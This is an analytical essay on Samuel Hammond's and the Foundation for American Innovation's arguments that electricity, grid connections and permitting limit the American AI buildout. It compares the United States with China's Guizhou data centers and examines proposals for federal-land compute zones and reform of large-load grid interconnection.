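# Samuel Hammond on energy, data centers and permitting for the AI buildout

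## Hammond's case that power and permits limit American AI

Samuel Hammond is chief economist and director of AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank in Washington. Before FAI, he worked as an economist for the Canadian government and ran social policy at the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, according to FAI's profile, *Samuel Hammond*. He argues that the United States leads the world in AI chips and models but is slow to build the power plants, grid connections and data centers they depend on, while China builds them quickly.

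Energy is mainly his colleagues' subject. Thomas Hochman led FAI's energy and infrastructure program until July 2026. Emmet Penney, a writer on nuclear power and the grid, then took over, and Hochman became a non-resident senior fellow, according to FAI's announcement, *Emmet Penney to Lead FAI's Energy & Infrastructure Program* (2026). In *The Techno Industrial Policy Playbook 2025*, a collection of policy proposals by many writers, Hochman wrote the chapter on environmental review and Penney the one on federal loans for nuclear power, while Hammond wrote about the Small Business Administration. Roughly speaking, Hammond explains why AI makes power urgent, and his colleagues supply much of the detail on how to get it built.

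### How electricity becomes AI

The chain begins at a power plant, which engineers rate by its nameplate capacity, the most it can produce at one moment. They measure large plants in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. A plant's average output is lower than its nameplate capacity, and its capacity factor is the average divided by the nameplate, around 90 percent for an American reactor and about 25 percent for a solar farm.

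Transmission lines carry the power to the data center. Before a new plant or a big new customer can join the grid, the utility has to study its effect on the grid and often install equipment, a process called interconnection. A data center that draws tens of megawatts or more counts as a "large load". The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, is now considering how such customers should connect. Some developers build a plant beside the data center instead, though states generally want to approve that too.

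Data centers use electricity to run and cool specialized chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. The computing power these chips supply is called compute. AI companies use it for training, in which a model learns patterns from vast amounts of data, and for inference, which means running the finished model for users. Training the largest models needs an enormous amount of power at one site, because the chips work best when cables link them directly, but inference can be spread over many smaller sites near customers.

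Developers need approval at nearly every step. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), a report by the company that makes the Claude models, lists the approvals and their usual delays. The data center, power plant and transmission line may each need land-use and environmental permits from federal, state and local authorities. State and local zoning can take years and is among the most common reasons energy projects fail. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they approve or fund a project, and those reviews can also take years. State utility commissions must approve transmission lines, and new lines have taken more than ten years on average since 2005. Connecting a new plant to the grid typically takes four to six years. A nuclear reactor also needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

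Most of these approvals have to come before construction begins. Anthropic expected a gigawatt-scale data center to take up to two years to build, so it concluded that a site meant to open in 2028 needed its preconstruction approvals by 2026. Anthropic has a stake in its recommendations because it buys computing power on a huge scale and would gain from faster permits. However, its evidence of delays comes from outside bodies such as the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

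### Chips now, power later

Hammond put chips first in *The Scramble for AI Computing Power*, a 2024 essay in American Affairs. His premise is that the computation needed to train a model grows exponentially with the model's capability, so power in an AI economy goes to whoever has large computing clusters and the energy to run them. On that measure, America was far ahead. Nvidia held 80 to 95 percent of the market for the most advanced AI chip designs, and US firms owned 70 percent of the world's cloud computing market. Export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, protected the lead.

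Hammond also raised electricity as a possible obstacle. Microsoft and Amazon were planning their own power generation, which he thought would be less necessary if transmission lines were easier to build. In March 2024, Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, rejected a data center application for the first time, partly because the site would have drawn 600 megawatts.

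A year later, power had become a top concern. *Developing an AI Action Plan*, FAI's early 2025 response to a government request for ideas, lists energy and compute first among its recommendations. The comment is almost certainly Hammond's work, since it is written in the first person and reuses lines from the American Affairs essay. According to the comment, China added 429 GW to its grid in 2024, while total American electricity generation had barely grown since 2008, and China might already have taken the lead in AI if not for the export controls of 2022 and 2023. In *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025), FAI's response to the plan the Trump administration published that July, the same writer again warned that China's easier access to energy and transmission could let it "leap-frog" America if it catches up on hardware. Hammond had made much the same argument that April on TBPN, an online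 technology show. According to TBPN Digest's *Foundation for American Innovation economist Samuel Hammond* (2025), he called chips America's only structural edge and energy the longer-run bottleneck, and suggested building 200 small reactors.

Hammond argues that a country's usable compute is limited by its supply of chips or power, whichever runs short first. China has run short of chips and the United States is heading toward a shortage of power, so American policy has to keep chips from China for as long as possible while it fixes the grid at home. Hammond doubts that the chip restrictions can last. His essay describes smugglers, Chinese firms renting banned chips in other countries' data centers, and a Chinese state-backed chipmaker, SMIC, that had produced advanced chips for Huawei phones on older equipment. If China closes the chip gap, power becomes the limit for both countries, and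 China is ahead on power. The United States would have to start building well before its chip lead ran out, because power lines and grid connections take so long.

Events in 2026 support his ordering. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) that chip production had become a binding constraint on the buildout because new factories take years to build. While chips are the scarcer input, permitting a power plant faster adds little compute this year, though it may add a good deal in 2030.

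The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported, however, that US projects moved faster than those in most other countries, and that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025. It also called that lead fragile, because constraints from grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition were all tightening. Some of Hammond's own figures also need care. According to a summary of his TBPN interview, he said the United States added no net new energy in a year when Anthropic counted several dozen gigawatts of new American capacity. Both could be right because, according to the FAI comment, new renewable plants had mostly replaced older sources of power, so the country was adding capacity without producing much more electricity.

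### State capacity, and whether it covers permits

State capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions on time and at reasonable cost, is a recurring theme in Hammond's writing on AI, though his main examples come from chip policy rather than power plants. In the American Affairs essay, he describes at length the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces the chip controls. It policed export licenses from a giant Excel spreadsheet, had only recently hired its second Mandarin speaker, and for a time had only one employee who could operate the system for publishing new rules. His other example is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, in which Congress set aside $54 billion to bring chipmaking home. The grants moved slowly, and factories in Ohio and Texas fell behind. Hammond blames what the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley calls the "procedure fetish"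 of American government. He ends by predicting that if America loses its lead, it will be because it failed to "innovate our governance fast enough, not our technology".

He went further in *Ninety-five theses on AI*, which he published on his newsletter, Second Best, in 2024. He wrote that government bureaucracies will need "firmware-level" reforms to keep up with AI, meaning changes to the civil service, procurement, administrative procedure and agency structure. He also argued that Congress will have to legislate at a rate not seen since Franklin Roosevelt was president, and that adding layers of process to the government's own use of AI raises the risk that government fails altogether.

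These theses concern a government trying to cope with AI, not permits for power plants. The July 2025 response also uses "state capacity" to refer to federal agencies adopting AI, and it lists energy permits separately, as regulatory barriers to remove. Linking state capacity to energy permits is therefore an inference, though a small one, since an agency that needs years for an environmental review looks a lot like one that cannot issue a grant.

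But it does not cover everything that stops a data center. When Loudoun County's board turned down the 600-megawatt project, local government did what it set out to do. More staff, better software and shorter reviews would help with a backlog, but they would not address opposition from neighbors who do not want the building.

The demand on Congress also looks too strong, at least for this problem. Congress passes few major laws, and it is more likely to get a handful of important things right and leave the executive room to act than to return to its pace of the 1930s. Anthropic argued that the executive branch could clear the way for the AI buildout without any new authority from Congress. FAI's own comment also leaned toward executive action. It asked for categorical exclusions, which exempt whole classes of project from full NEPA review, for national security exemptions from other environmental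 laws, and for a "Data Center Czar" to coordinate the effort.

### Looser rules for building, tighter ones for labs

Hammond also supports some AI regulation. In his theses, he calls close monitoring of the most capable models a vital national interest and defends mandatory safety tests and disclosures for training runs that cost more than $100 million. He thought the best policy probably "combines targeted regulation with comprehensive deregulation across most sectors". In *The Narrow Path*, a 2025 Center for Humane Technology podcast interview, he said he would like stricter oversight of AI labs and a "jubilee" on existing rules in most industries, because those rules no longer fit the world. He listed energy permitting and data centers among the domestic problems to fix.

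The FAI comment likewise pairs its proposals on permits with calls for a round-the-clock government center to follow developments at the leading labs and a revised version of President Biden's requirement that developers report on powerful models. It proposes choosing which models to regulate by what they can do, whereas in his 2024 theses Hammond favored going by the amount of compute used in training, a crude but simple measure.

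### Does more power buy more capability?

That change of measure looks wise now, but the reason complicates the argument about power. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which was the reporting threshold in Biden's order. Vladimir Nesov, in a LessWrong comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that "most" leaves open whether the very largest models used more.

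Performing 10^26 operations in three months would take roughly 45 megawatts, less than a tenth of the power of a site that Loudoun County turned away. This estimate assumes Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, which performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, the work would take some 32,000 chips, and the power figure includes their servers and cooling.

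So a shortage of power need not stop American companies from training a leading model, but it would hurt their research and their ability to serve users. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments use chips, which may be why Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic treats how it divides its compute as one of three public indicators of that pace. Inference also takes power, and each new user adds to the demand. Hammond's claim is therefore stronger when applied to how much research a country can do and how widely it can use AI than to the size of a single training run. He allowed for something like this in 2024, when he warned that new algorithms could make the American lead in chips matter less. Such algorithms would also reduce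 the importance of China's lead in electricity.

Companies are buying compute as if it still matters. The Center for a New American Security reported that demand was still growing exponentially in 2026 and had exceeded many chip manufacturers' forecasts.

Anthropic forecast in July 2025 that the United States would need at least 50 GW for AI by 2028. The company expected a single training run to use a 2 GW data center in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. With a handful of American developers competing, training would take 20 to 25 GW in total, and many experts expected inference to need at least as much. The research firm SemiAnalysis had also forecast that AI computing equipment in the United States would need 56 GW in 2028, not counting cooling, and the RAND Corporation had forecast 117 GW for AI worldwide that year.

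When Anthropic made the forecast, it judged that the United States was not on track to meet this demand and that infrastructure shortages might start to limit American AI significantly by 2028. Kaplan's figures suggest that the training half of the forecast may have been too high, at least if algorithms keep improving at their recent rate. The inference half depends on how many people and companies use AI and how heavily, and cheaper models could well increase that use.

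## The comparison with China: Guizhou's data centers and building on federal land

Hammond's fullest comparison with China is *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an article he wrote with Farrell Gregory for American Affairs in May 2026. It covers China's whole industrial policy for AI, including robotics and university labs, but the part on data centers is most relevant to power and permits.

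Gregory and Hammond start by contrasting how the two countries regulate AI. The United States mostly leaves AI software alone but imposes many layers of rules on power plants, transmission lines and data centers. China does nearly the reverse. It makes companies register proprietary data and sometimes requires ethics committees to oversee how they use algorithms, but it organizes and subsidizes the physical buildout. Gregory and Hammond concede that it is too simple to picture American lawyers holding up construction while Chinese engineers race ahead, and they offer the contrast only as a starting point. That caution is sensible, since the United States has built far more AI compute than China despite its heavier construction rules. The contrast is more useful for judging which country will find it easier to keep building.

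### Moving the work to the power

China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, launched a national data center program called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" in 2022, with eight computing hubs and ten clusters of data centers. Most demand for AI comes from the coastal cities, while inland provinces such as Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have cheap power, cool weather and plenty of land. The program puts data centers inland and connects them to the coast, so a startup in Shanghai can train a model on machines in Inner Mongolia.

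Guizhou's distance from Hong Kong and Beijing adds little delay. A signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel from Gui'an, the province's main data-center district, to the Hong Kong region and 18 milliseconds to the Beijing region, according to Guiyang Daily (2025). Delays this short hardly matter for training models or rendering films, two of Gui'an's businesses.

America has no equivalent program. Private companies choose their own sites, subject to local permits, while regional grid operators, state commissions and FERC share oversight of transmission. Gregory and Hammond argue that this division of authority makes it very hard to plan compute, network links and power lines together.

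Chinese provinces also compete for Beijing's favor. Local officials win promotion by delivering visible results in industries the central government prioritizes, and provinces that want money from the 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) national AI fund usually have to contribute some of their own. Many cities offer "computing power vouchers", which typically pay 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting compute. Hangzhou, home of the AI company DeepSeek, has offered up to $1.1 million per voucher. These sums help small companies but would not pay for a leading model, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* points out.

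Gregory and Hammond give two accounts of how Guizhou came to specialize in data centers. Early in the article, they say central planning "forces" western provinces into the role. Later, they say the provinces that found useful roles "did not receive instructions from Beijing" and followed their natural advantages. The history mostly supports the second account, because China's three state telecom companies began building data centers in Gui'an in 2013, nine years before the national program.

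But other inland provinces share Guizhou's specialty. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, had 125 exaFLOPS of computing power by mid-2026 and its own voucher budget, according to Lian Peng (2026). (An exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second.) Hu and Ma (2026) reported in *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects* that Gansu, another inland province, expected to pass 150 exaFLOPS in 2026. The inland provinces have specialized relative to the coast, but they compete with one another for much the same business.

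### What Guizhou has built

Guizhou is a mountainous and historically poor province with no leading AI company. Gregory and Hammond write that its computing power should reach 190 exaFLOPS in 2026, across more than fifty data centers. The 190 exaFLOPS figure is the province's own target, and the data center count includes sites still under construction, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Guizhou had 176.57 exaFLOPS by the end of July, according to a provincial advertisement in People's Daily (2026). Most of this is in Gui'an, where 15 of 27 very large data centers were operating that month, according to the provincial government's website (*Gui'an New Area builds China's premier data and computing hub*, 2026).

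To serve them, the local utility built a 220-kilovolt substation, four 110-kilovolt substations and 130 dedicated lines. Gregory and Hammond add that a 500-kilovolt substation under construction will supply another 4 GW, but it had already entered service on March 27, two months before their article came out. Work started in February 2025 and the project cost 510 million yuan, or about $75 million, according to Guiyang Daily (2026). Thirteen months is very quick for a project of this size, which supports their contrast with American projects, where they say permits, environmental review and the wait for a grid connection can take up to a decade.

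A substation doesn't generate anything, though. It takes power from high-voltage lines and steps it down for local use, so the 4 GW is the most that it can deliver. The electricity has to come from Guizhou's power plants. Gregory and Hammond mention cheap hydropower, but coal is just as much a mainstay of the province's supply, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Will Guizhou Emerge as China's AI Data Centre Powerhouse?*

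They write that demand for Gui'an's data centers rose more than 517 percent in a year, which looks wrong. According to Guiyang Daily, electricity use grew 517.18 percent in 2024 at a single data center, Tencent's. The whole cluster's use grew 54.25 percent, which is still very fast.

### How many chips is 190 exaFLOPS?

Gregory and Hammond estimate that Guizhou's computing power equals about 47,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or a quarter of the computing power at Colossus, the Memphis data center of Elon Musk's company xAI. The estimate depends on numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number, because a chip's top speed is higher with shorter, less exact numbers.

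For the H100, NVIDIA lists 3,958 teraFLOPS (trillions of calculations a second) at 8-bit precision, 1,979 at 16-bit and 67 at 32-bit. The 8-bit and 16-bit figures assume "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Without it, both speeds halve, according to NVIDIA's datasheet. Dividing 190 exaFLOPS by the 8-bit speed with sparsity gives 48,000 chips, so Gregory and Hammond must have used roughly that speed, the highest on the list.

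Chinese sources, however, state AI computing power at 16-bit precision, as Guiyang Daily did for Gui'an in 2025 and a report carried by the National Bureau of Statistics (2026) did for the whole country. Using the 16-bit speed doubles the number of chips, and leaving out sparsity, which most training does not use, doubles it again.

| Precision assumed | H100 speed (teraFLOPS) | H100s equal to 190 exaFLOPS | Compared with Colossus | Estimated power |
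|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 | 48,000 | a quarter | 90 MW |
| 16-bit, with sparsity | 1,979 | 96,000 | half | 180 MW |
| 16-bit, without sparsity | about 990 | 192,000 | about equal | 350 MW |
| 32-bit | 67 | 2.8 million | 15 times | 5,200 MW |

The third row is probably the fairest. On that basis, Guizhou has about as much AI compute as Colossus, four times what the article suggests. That is still modest for a whole province with many sites, since one American company has as much in one place.

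The power column assumes that each H100 draws its maximum of 700 watts and that the rest of the server brings this to about 1.3 kilowatts. Cooling and other overhead add 42 percent, the average for Chinese data centers according to Huanqiu (2025), a Chinese news site. The 32-bit row can't be right, because it implies three times the power that Gui'an's utility expects the whole district to need in the next few years.

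### Chips or power?

At 350 megawatts, Guizhou's AI chips would use less than a tenth of what the new substation can deliver. The true share is probably higher, since about 90 percent of the province's hardware is Chinese-made and Chinese chips are less efficient than Nvidia's. Even if the chips need twice the power, the share would be less than a fifth. Gui'an's utility expects total demand in the district to pass 1.7 gigawatts between 2026 and 2030, which would also leave plenty of spare capacity.

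The national figures support the same conclusion. China had 2,185 exaFLOPS of AI computing power at the end of June 2026, according to the report carried by the National Bureau of Statistics. By the same arithmetic, the chips would draw about 4 GW, or perhaps 8 GW if they were less efficient. All computing in China, including ordinary servers, used 196 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 22 GW and only 1.9 percent of the country's electricity, according to Global Neighbours' *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*.

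China's constraint is chips, as Hammond has argued since 2024. Gregory and Hammond attribute China's shortage of compute partly to export controls and partly to American companies' stronger belief that more compute makes better models. Chinese companies have responded by building data centers in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

The limit can change, though. China's AI computing power grew 177 percent in the year to June 2026, so the controls have slowed its growth without stopping it. Two more years at that rate would raise its power needs from about 4 GW to about 30 GW. China could probably generate that much, but delivering it to the right places may be harder. Experts at an industry forum in May 2026 said data centers were already creating new problems for grid planners, according to Caixin's *China's AI Boom Puts New Strains on the Grid, Experts Say* (2026). They were less concerned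 about the total amount of electricity than about whether local grids could deliver it when data centers needed it.

### Did China add 446 gigawatts in a year?

According to TBPN Digest, Hammond said in his April 2025 interview that China had added 446 GW of capacity the year before, a 20 percent increase, while the United States added no net new energy. China's National Energy Administration reported about 3,350 GW of capacity at the end of 2024. That was about 429 GW more than a year earlier, an increase of just under 15 percent. FAI's written comment also uses the 429 GW figure. Since the 446 GW figure comes from a summary of the interview, the error may not be Hammond's.

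The American half of the claim is wrong on the usual measures. The US Energy Information Administration counted 48.6 GW of new large power plants and batteries in 2024, against about 7.5 GW of retirements, and electricity generation rose by about 3 percent. Hammond's claim would have been easier to defend if it had excluded renewables, because the country probably retired more coal and gas capacity than it added in gas and nuclear.

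Nameplate capacity overstates how much power the new plants in both countries produce on average, since most of them were wind and solar. Of China's 429 GW increase, roughly 277 GW was solar, 80 GW was wind and 54 GW was thermal, mostly coal. Over a year, Chinese solar farms average about 14 percent of their nameplate capacity, wind farms about 24 percent and thermal plants about 50 percent. Including some hydropower and nuclear, the increase comes to about 95 GW of average output.

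About 10 GW of the American additions were batteries, which store electricity but don't produce it. The rest would produce about 11 GW on average, or around 8 GW after retirements. China's lead is therefore about ten to one in both nameplate capacity and average output.

The gap was similar in 2025. China added about 540 GW and the United States about 53 GW, before retirements and again including many batteries. China's wind and solar capacity together passed its thermal capacity for the first time that year, according to *China's total power use exceeds 10 trillion kWh in 2025* (2026). China's power industry federation forecast more than 400 GW of new capacity from renewables alone in 2026, as reported in Zhitong Finance's *China Telecommunication Union* (2026).

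These figures are good evidence that China can build quickly, but weaker evidence that it has power to spare for AI, because most of the new electricity goes to factories, homes and electric cars.

### The costs of China's approach

Competition between provinces also produces waste. In July 2025, Xi Jinping complained that local officials were all pursuing AI, computing power and electric vehicles. "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" he asked. Gregory and Hammond, who report the complaint, compare the duplication with earlier gluts in solar panels and electric vehicles. They treat Guizhou as an exception because it chose a role that suits it.

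Guizhou may be less of an exception than they think. By August 2025, Gui'an had planned 1.45 million standard server racks but powered up only 162,000. A state-owned power company's data center there had filled 35 percent of its racks two years after it was finished. CAICT (2025), a Chinese state research institute, found that use of AI data centers varied widely across the country and that those led by local governments especially were not delivering enough value. An official gets credit for opening a data center even if it sits empty and adds nothing to China's AI.

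Gregory and Hammond think the United States could do something like "Eastern Data, Western Computing" by putting multi-gigawatt data centers on federal land in the West, close to major power lines and fiber-optic cables. They do not propose copying China's whole system. They imagine an American version in which New York and Miami hand out compute vouchers, while the federal government steers data centers to Montana and Wyoming and sets targets for how quickly private companies adopt AI. To Americans, they write, this might seem "incoherent or tyrannical in its overreach".

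### Special Compute Zones

They credit this idea to the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, which developed it in a series called *Compute in America*. The institute proposed "Special Compute Zones", where the federal government would speed up permits for AI data centers of at least 5 GW each and help finance new types of power plant. In return, AI companies would have to protect their models from theft by foreign governments.

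The institute argued that companies underinvest in security because any company that slows down to protect itself may fall behind its rivals. They value fast access to power so much that the government can ask for a lot in exchange. Electricity for an H100 costs only about 5 percent as much per year as the chip and its share of the data center, so developers care far more about getting power soon than getting it cheaply. The bargain also fits Hammond's support for looser rules for building and tighter ones for AI labs.

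Another advantage of federal land is that local governments have less control over it, so a county board like Loudoun's could not easily block a project there. The institute also suggested old coal and nuclear sites because they already have much of the necessary grid equipment.

The government has adopted much of the first half of the bargain. In April 2025, the Department of Energy's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025) offered land for data centers and aimed to have some operating by the end of 2027. The department promised quick permits but did not mention security commitments in return.

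NOTUS's *Trump Administration Announces Another Data Center on Federal Land* describes two very large projects that have followed. At Paducah, Kentucky, where the government once enriched uranium, developers plan a data center with 2 GW of gas-fired power and more than 2.5 GW of batteries. In southern Ohio, the developer SB Energy plans a 10 GW data center, about six times the demand that Gui'an's utility expects for its whole district. Both are still plans, while Gui'an's substation is running. Neither site is in the West, but old nuclear sites often already have transmission lines, and a data center there raises fewer environmental objections because the land is already polluted.

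Building on public land in the West has proved harder. Developers need a right-of-way from the Bureau of Land Management, which involves more environmental review and gives opponents more chances to object. According to Groetzinger's *Data Center Doug wants to "manufacture intelligence" on your public lands* (2026), the bureau approved its first AI data center in June 2026, a 167-megawatt project near Boulder City, Nevada. That project is far smaller than what Gregory and Hammond have in mind.

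The bureau had previously approved a 19-megawatt solar farm on the site. It declared the data center "substantially the same" as the solar farm, reused the old environmental review and skipped public comment. Boulder City's government says it learned of the change from the developer, and its council voted to appeal. The Sierra Club and the Center for Biological Diversity have sued. The Interior Department defends the project as part of public land's growing role in supporting new technology, but the shortcut doesn't look worth the risk. If a court rejects it, the developer may have to wait for a new review anyway, after losing months to the lawsuit.

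Groetzinger writes for the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group that opposes these projects, but she cites polls by other organizations. Gallup found in March 2026 that 71 percent of Americans would oppose a data center in their area, and a Colorado College poll found that 80 percent of Western voters saw data centers as a threat to water. Representative Rashida Tlaib, a Michigan Democrat, has introduced a bill to ban AI data centers on all federal land. Building on federal land bypasses county boards, but Congress or the next Interior secretary could still stop the projects.

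## Connecting data centers to the grid: the American Gigawatts proposal

A data center on federal land does not have to go through the county board, but unless it has its own power plant, it still has to connect to the grid, which is often the slowest step. A developer can build a data center in 18 to 24 months, while a grid connection takes four to five years, according to FAI's *Grid Policy for the AI Demand Surge* (2026). If the site needs a new transmission line, the line often takes seven to twelve years. *Large Load Reform*, an analysis by Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that developers in some regions wait as long as seven years for a connection.

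### Why the wait is so long

The utility's study must determine whether its lines and substations can carry the extra power when demand is highest, which depends on which other customers are waiting to connect. If one data center takes the last spare capacity on a line, the next may have to help pay for a new line.

Most utilities handle connection requests first come, first served. American Affairs' *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?* explains that developers often apply at several sites for the same project because they can't easily tell which site will get power soonest. The extra applications lengthen the line. Grouping requests helps only somewhat, because the projects in a group share the cost of upgrades, and when one drops out, the utility has to divide that project's share among the rest.

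This process also has no national rules. In 2023, FERC reformed how power plants connect, but large loads still face what the Institute for Progress calls a "patchwork of inconsistent utility practices".

### What the Energy Secretary asked for

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider writing national rules for customers using more than 20 megawatts, roughly the demand of 16,500 homes, and set a deadline of April 30, 2026. He wanted these customers to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they cause, and grid operators to study them alongside new power plants. Customers willing to cut their power use when asked might get their studies done in 60 days, according to Latitude Media, an energy news outlet.

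States objected that FERC would take over their authority. Federal law leaves retail power sales to the states, and a data center that buys from its local utility is a retail customer. But a very large one may connect directly to an interstate transmission line, which FERC regulates, so both sides have a case. The law firm White & Case noted that Wright conceded FERC "has not exerted jurisdiction over load interconnections."

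*What's at Stake in FERC's Large Load Proposal?*, a CSIS review of the comments FERC received, reports that technology companies mostly wanted a stronger federal role, while states and many utilities opposed it. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, asked for a threshold of 100 megawatts instead of 20, according to ENR, a construction trade magazine. The higher threshold would leave midsized factories under state rules and still cover most of the data centers that worry grid planners.

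### What FAI proposed

FAI published *American Gigawatts* (2025) on November 13, three weeks after Wright's request. The paper has no named author, so it is best read as the think tank's position and not as Hammond's own work. *American Gigawatts* blames the delays on "misaligned incentives" between grid operators and data center developers. It says that "targeted technical and policy interventions" can supply power for AI, keep rates low and modernize the grid. According to its subtitle, data centers should pay for it. The same day, FAI also released *Fast-Tracking Power for American AI, Keeping Rates Low, and Modernizing the Grid* (2025), which has an identical summary but a title that doesn't mention making data centers pay.

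The essay in American Affairs, which is not FAI's, gives a good account of utilities' bad incentives. Regulators let a utility earn a return on what it invests, so it profits by building more and has less reason to get more out of the lines it already owns. Some data center developers have offered to pay for their own grid equipment, or even to build it and hand it over. Many utilities have fought these offers, presumably because they earn no return on equipment that a customer paid for. Utilities could shorten the wait for a connection, but they don't lose money each month it continues, as developers do.

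FAI made more specific recommendations in February 2026, in *Grid Policy for the AI Demand Surge*. This is a separate paper, again with no named author, and its list should not be read back into *American Gigawatts*. FAI divided the work among four groups:

- States should make data centers carry the financial risk of the equipment built for them. FAI's model is Virginia, where large customers put up collateral and commit to a minimum level of demand.
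- FERC should enforce its penalties for interconnection delays, encourage software that processes applications automatically, and have neighboring grids run their studies at the same time. It should also make utilities consider cheaper technologies before they approve new equipment.
- Grid operators should write clear procedures for large loads and plan for a range of possible demand instead of a single forecast.
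- Congress should let FERC approve nationally significant power lines when states do not, and should shorten environmental reviews.

Leaving retail rates to the states avoids part of the dispute over federal authority, but the proposal for Congress would make another part worse because states also object to federal control over power lines.

### A 500-megawatt example

A developer who applied in January 2026 to connect a 500-megawatt data center would have the building ready by January 2028 at the latest. FAI puts the wait for a grid connection at four to five years, so the connection would arrive in 2030 or early 2031, and the building would sit without grid power for two or three years. If the project needed a new transmission line, the connection could take until between 2033 and 2038.

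SemiAnalysis describes utilities that offer a developer 500 megawatts in 2027 and later push the date to 2029 because they can't get transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers sooner. In the meantime, the developer may have to post large deposits or letters of credit, or sign a "take-or-pay" contract, which requires it to pay for power even if it doesn't use it.

Many developers would rather build their own power plant. SemiAnalysis estimates that a plant for an off-grid data center with 1 GW of computing equipment costs about $5 billion, so this one would cost roughly $2.5 billion. It also estimates that an AI company can earn the cost back in 20 days by selling access to its models. That assumes very high prices and heavily used chips, but even with a tenth of the profit, the company would recover the cost in about seven months. Majkut and colleagues report that SemiAnalysis expects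 developers to build more than 40 GW of data centers with their own power.

The reforms FAI proposed in February would change several of these steps. Software would sort the application sooner, and neighboring grids would study it in parallel. Before ordering a new line, the utility would have to check whether technology could let the existing one carry more power. For instance, sensors can show when cool or windy weather makes that safe. The developer would put up collateral and pay for a minimum amount of power, as it may already have to in some places.

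The time this would save is hard to estimate. If the wait fell to two years, the data center could open on schedule. But faster studies would not make transformers available any sooner, and FERC's penalties would help mainly with power plants, since its 2023 reforms did not cover large loads. The proposal would probably save the most time at sites where the grid has spare capacity and paperwork is the main delay.

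### Who pays for the grid

Regulators set a utility's rates by adding up its costs and dividing by the amount of power it sells. Suppose a utility spends $100 to sell 100 units of power, so each unit costs $1, and a data center then buys 10 more. The price for everyone falls to about 95 cents if serving the data center adds $5 in costs, but rises to about $1.05 if it adds $15.

Both have happened. Between 2019 and 2024, North Dakota had the fastest demand growth of any state and also the steepest drop in retail prices, but it had spare grid capacity and plenty of cheap generation. According to the American Affairs essay, most places now look more like the second case. Since 2019 the price of wires and cables has risen 152 percent and the price of transformers 89 percent, compared with 29 percent for consumer prices overall, and borrowing also costs more.

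FAI argues that connecting data centers to the grid is good for households, because a data center that uses its own power plant instead doesn't help pay for shared lines. This argument holds only if the data center pays at least as much as it adds to the utility's costs. Collateral and minimum payments make that more likely, but states have to set them high enough.

Some evidence suggests households are already paying. In the region run by PJM, the country's largest grid operator, the price of reserving power plants for peak hours rose tenfold between 2024 and 2025, and FAI says this added roughly $20 a month to bills in the affected areas. But the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, finds no evidence that data centers are yet a major driver of residential rates. Both findings could be true, since PJM's region includes Loudoun County, which has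 an unusual concentration of data centers. The institute still wants protections in place before demand grows further.

Wright proposed charging large customers for every upgrade they trigger. Steelmakers replied that a technology company can absorb such a bill but a new steel mill often can't. A new line may also later serve everyone, so state commissions, utilities and technology companies suggested a compromise where the large customer pays upfront and gets some of the money back if the line benefits the wider grid. That seems fairer than either extreme, though someone would have to measure the benefit, and the companies would argue for a high estimate.

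In March 2026, seven large AI companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to pay for all the grid upgrades their data centers need and to "bring, build, or buy" enough new generation to supply them. It is only a pledge, and the promise to supply new generation is difficult to keep. Most states give a local utility a monopoly that makes it illegal for a data center to arrange its own supply, according to American Affairs.

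### How much of the demand is real?

Skeptics such as the energy analyst Amory Lovins think forecasts of data center demand are inflated, which could leave other customers paying for unused plants and lines. Applications to connect to the grid are certainly inflated. In Texas, where peak demand is a little under 90 GW, they imply demand of 278 GW by the end of the decade, including 149 GW from data centers. The state's grid operator considers 145 GW by 2031 more reasonable, and the American Affairs essay calls it doubtful that Texas could manage even that.

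National forecasts of how much peak demand will grow by 2030 also vary widely, from 103 to 197 GW, according to Phenomenal World (2026). The difference is nearly the capacity of the American nuclear fleet.

FAI replies that "the world's most creditworthy companies" are behind this surge, unlike earlier false alarms. Four of them committed about $400 billion to capital spending in 2025. This is a fair point about demand growth, but a particular project may belong to a small developer that hopes to find a tenant later. Collateral addresses that risk better, because a developer that has to put up real money for each application will file fewer of them, and the utility keeps the money if the project fails.

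The length of the commitment matters too, because a gas plant can run for 30 years or more. Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, reported that thirteen governors and the Trump administration urged PJM to require 15-year contracts between large technology companies and power plants. Bills in Congress were weaker. One from Senator Chris Van Hollen would only have made states "consider" longer minimum contracts, and two others did not mention contract length.

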